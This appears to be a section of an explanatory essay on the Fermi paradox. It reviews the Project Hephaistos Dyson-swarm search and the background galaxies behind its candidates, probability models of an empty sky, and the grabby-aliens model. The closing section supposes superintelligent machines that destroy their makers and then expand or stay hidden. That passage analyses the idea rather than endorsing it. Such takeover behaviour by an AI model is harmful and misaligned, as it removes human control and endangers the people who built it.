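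### Enclosed stars in the Milky Way

Astronomers have also looked for individual stars surrounded by Dyson swarms, which is mainly a test for civilisations that stay near home. Griffith and colleagues reason that if spacefarers usually fill their galaxy, most galaxies should be either full or empty, so a few scattered swarms would suggest that something stops civilisations from spreading.

Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs, or roughly 1,000 light years. About 320,000 showed up at the two longest WISE wavelengths, where a swarm would be brightest. The team compared these stars with 220,745 models of a star whose swarm captures at least a tenth of its light and has a temperature between 100 and 700 kelvins, and found 11,243 good matches. They used a neural network to remove stars in dusty nebulae, then removed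 stars that looked young, had unreliable data or fell below a minimum signal strength, which left 368. After inspecting the images by eye, they rejected 328 as blends with other objects and 33 for other faults. The remaining seven, labelled A to G, were all M dwarfs, which are small, cool stars.

Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the candidates were ordinary M dwarfs, and the ones whose spectra they took showed no clear signs of youth. This makes the warm dust often found around young stars a less likely explanation. A better-supported explanation involves distant galaxies with so much hot dust that they are bright in the infrared but otherwise almost invisible. WISE's images are blurry at long wavelengths, so if one of these galaxies lies almost directly behind a star, its infrared light seems to come from the star.

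*Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources near candidates A, B and G that appeared to be galaxies with active black holes. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) confirmed this for G. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, July 2026) compared the exact positions of the stars with those of the infrared sources. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, July 2026) published James Webb Space Telescope images of D and E.

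| Candidate | What follow-up observations found | Case for a background galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A radio source in line with the star | Suggestive |
| B | Radio and infrared sources about 3 arcseconds from the star | Strong |
| C | A probable galaxy 3.6 arcseconds from the star, at the position of the infrared source | Strong |
| D | A galaxy about 1 arcsecond from the star | Confirmed |
| E | A galaxy about 1 arcsecond from the star | Confirmed |
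| F | A slight shift in position at one wavelength | Marginal |
| G | An active galaxy about 5 arcseconds from the star | Confirmed |

A swarm warm enough to match D or E would lie within about one Earth–Sun distance of its star, far too close for the Webb telescope to separate the two. The telescope instead showed a second object beside each star, whose spectrum puts it billions of light years away. At 15 micrometres, the star in D supplies only about 2% of the light.

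Ren and colleagues had found no obvious contamination in D, so a clean result from their method is weak evidence that a candidate is genuine. They also examined three stars, H, I and J, whose signals had been too weak for the original list. H and J show marginal signs of contamination, while star I shows no obvious signs.

Zackrisson and colleagues also explain why the 2024 team underestimated how many stars would line up with a background galaxy by chance. By the team's own figures, about 12 stars in every million have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. The team applied this rate only to the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at long wavelengths, which gives two or three chance alignments. But some of those stars may have been in that group only because a galaxy behind them supplied the infrared light. Applying the rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60 alignments. That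 figure is too high, since many of those galaxies would be obvious in visible light, but it shows how seven false candidates could arise.

No search has yet confirmed an enclosed star. Some of the 5 million stars could still be enclosed, because the search couldn't detect very cold swarms or ones that capture little light, and it would have rejected a real swarm that lay in front of a galaxy.

### Three explanations that silence can't separate

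Suppose N civilisations arose early enough and near enough for us to see what they did. If each had a chance *e* of expanding, and an expansion had a chance *s* of being visible from here, the probability of seeing nothing is

(1 − *es*)^N ≈ e^(−N*es*).

If there were 1,000 civilisations and each had a 1% chance of expanding visibly, the chance of seeing no expansion would be about 0.004%. Seeing none is therefore good evidence that the product N*es* is small, probably less than about three. But we can't tell from this whether there are few civilisations (N), they very rarely expand (*e*), or their expansion is hard to see (*s*).

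In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord defend the view that civilisations are few. Earlier writers often multiplied single best guesses for quantities such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. This can give a large expected number of civilisations even when there is a good chance of none. For example, if a galaxy has a 10% chance of containing 1,000 civilisations and a 90% chance of containing none, the average is 100, but the galaxy is probably empty. Sandberg and his colleagues instead used the full range of scientific uncertainty and took into account that no other civilisations have been detected. They put the probability that we are alone in the Milky Way at between 53% and 99.6%, and in the observable universe at between 39% and 85%.

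If there is a good chance that no other civilisations exist, the absence of visible expansion is only weak evidence about motives. Suppose we think it equally likely that there were 1,000 other civilisations and that there were none. Suppose we also think it equally likely that half of all civilisations expand visibly and that only one in 10,000 does. If half expand, we would see nothing only if there were no other civilisations, so the probability of seeing nothing is about 50%. If one in 10,000 expands, that probability is about 95%. Seeing nothing therefore lowers our confidence that expansion is common from 50% to 34%. If we had been certain that the 1,000 civilisations existed, our confidence would have fallen almost to zero.

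If civilisations rarely expand, the cause must apply to nearly all of them. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord point out that the self-destruction of 99% of civilisations would do little to explain the silence, because 10,000 out of a million would still remain. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that exponential growth may be unsustainable for any civilisation. Like Wong and Bartlett's argument about cities, this gives a civilisation a reason to grow more slowly but not to avoid expanding altogether.

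Expansion could also be hard to see if, for instance, agents have taken their territory but are waiting for the universe to cool before using it. The WISE surveys might miss even agents that are computing now. A surface at 300 kelvins radiates most strongly at about 10 micrometres, but one at 30 kelvins peaks at about 100 micrometres, well beyond the longest WISE wavelength. To find agents that run cold machines to save energy, *Slysh haloes* (2026) recommends searching at submillimetre wavelengths, between infrared and radio.

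### Why we would rarely see a fast expansion

Fast expansion is hard to see for a different reason, which applies even if it lights up the whole sky. We can see an expansion only after its light has reached us and before its probes have. If it starts D light years away and travels at a fraction *v* of light speed, and we ignore the expansion of space, that period lasts

D(1/*v* − 1) years.

Once the probes arrive, they may take Earth's resources or prevent anyone like us from evolving. Observers who see an untouched sky therefore live either where the light has not reached or in the short interval between the arrival of the light and the arrival of the probes.

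The physicist S. Jay Olson built this into a model of the whole universe, beginning with *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014). Expansions start at random places and spread as spheres. The share of space that none has reached by time *t* is

*g*(*t*) = exp[−∫ *f*(*t*′) V(*t*′, *t*) d*t*′],

where *f*(*t*′) is the rate at which expansions start in each unit of volume at the earlier time *t*′, and V(*t*′, *t*) is the volume that one of them has filled by time *t*. The integral is the average number of expansions that have had time to reach a given place.

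A simplified case shows how strong the bias is. Suppose space doesn't expand, new expansions start at a constant rate, and the integral equals 1, so that expanding civilisations have already filled 63% of space. The number of expansions whose light could have reached a given place is 1/*v*³ times the number whose probes could have reached it. An observer in the remaining 37% of space therefore sees 1/*v*³ − 1 expansions on average.

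| Speed | Time between light and probes, from a billion light years away | Average number in view | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 1 billion years | 7 | 0.1% |
| 0.8*c* | 250 million years | 0.95 | 39% |
| 0.9*c* | 111 million years | 0.37 | 69% |
| 0.99*c* | 10 million years | 0.03 | 97% |
| 0.999*c* | 1 million years | 0.003 | 99.7% |

When expanding civilizations have filled nearly two-thirds of the universe, almost all observers in the remaining space see an empty sky if the expansion moves at 0.99*c*, but almost none do if it moves at half the speed of light. An empty sky is therefore strong evidence against a universe crowded with slow, visible expanders, but hardly any evidence against one crowded with fast ones.

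The bias also limits what the galaxy survey can show. Probes that left a galaxy 100 million light years away at 0.99*c* would reach us only a million years after the light from their launch. The survey could detect such an expansion only if it was carried out between those two arrivals. The survey is a much better test for civilisations that fill their own galaxy and stop there.

### The grabby aliens model

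Robin Hanson, whose 1998 frontier model favoured fast settlers, developed Olson's approach with three colleagues in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They call a civilisation "loud" if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the space it occupies, and they call the loud aliens in their own simple model "grabby".

Their argument starts from when humanity appeared. If intelligent life requires *n* "hard steps", each so unlikely that most planets never complete it, the chance that a planet has completed all of them by time *t* grows as *t*ⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so if their planets are habitable, most intelligent life should appear far in the future. Hanson and colleagues conclude that humanity looks implausibly early, unless there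 are fewer than two hard steps and habitable planets don't last long. Their explanation is that grabby civilisations will eventually fill the universe, so any civilisation that finds it empty must have appeared before then.

The model has three parameters: the number of hard steps, estimated from the history of life on Earth; the rate at which grabby civilisations appear, estimated from our own date; and their speed, estimated from the fact that we see none. On these estimates, grabby civilisations now control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. If grabby civilisations grow out of quiet ones, we can expect even one other quiet civilisation in the whole history of our galaxy only if at most about one quiet civilisation in 10,000 becomes grabby.

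These estimates depend on the claim that we are early. If planets around small stars are uninhabitable, for example because the stars' flares strip away their air, then most of the future time that seems available for life is not, and the date we appeared needs no special explanation. It also needs none if life on Earth spent most of its history waiting for oxygen to build up rather than for improbable accidents. The argument also treats humanity as a random draw from all civilisations, including ones that don't yet exist, and philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound.

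The estimate of speed also assumes that we would notice an expansion if its light had reached us. If expansions are faint, seeing none is weak evidence of how fast they are. Olson accepts in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) that his modelling is consistent both with expanding civilisations that we can't observe and with there being none. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) keeps the same structure but replaces continuous space with separate galaxies, each of which can produce its own expanders or receive them from elsewhere. It describes its model as a minimal version of Olson's.

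None of these models can show that advanced agents want to expand, because they assume that some do. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) defines an expanding civilisation as one with the instrumental goal of controlling as many resources as possible. The models calculate what the sky would look like if such civilisations existed, not whether a superintelligence would become one.

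### Whether AI could explain the silence

An empty sky doesn't support the idea that superintelligent machines commonly destroy the civilisations that build them, because a machine that destroyed its makers and then expanded would be as visible as its makers would have been. If 1,000 civilisations each had a 1% chance of being replaced by such a machine, and its expansion was visible, the probability of an empty sky would again be 0.004%. If anything, an empty sky counts against such machines being common, as much as it counts against expansion by anyone else.

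AI that destroys its makers could explain the absence of visible expansion only if it then stayed at home, stopped working or kept out of sight. A superintelligence with a satiable goal might need nothing beyond its home star. But for an even chance of seeing no expansion after 1,000 civilisations, the chance that each produced a visible expansion would have to be below 0.07%. Nearly every such machine would need to be satisfied with the resources it had, although one insatiable goal among many could be enough to make it expand.

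*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests instead that machines do spread, but without harvesting energy on the scale of a galaxy. It accepts that the silence implies that loud, galaxy-wide civilisations are rare or absent, but objects that Hanson and colleagues' model can't rule out quiet ones. It recommends looking for small signs, such as alien artefacts on the Moon, which spacecraft images might reveal. Quiet expansion suits an agent that wants to explore or guard territory while using little power. It suits the pi system less well, unless the system is saving its energy for later. So far, we would expect to observe the same things whether quiet machines existed or not.

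Machines might also be hard to see because they are fast. If superintelligent systems launch probes at 0.99*c* and their makers could have reached only half the speed of light, the machines' probes would be visible for about a hundredth as long before they arrived. An empty sky is therefore compatible with superintelligences that travel close to the physical limit, but also with nobody ever having built one.
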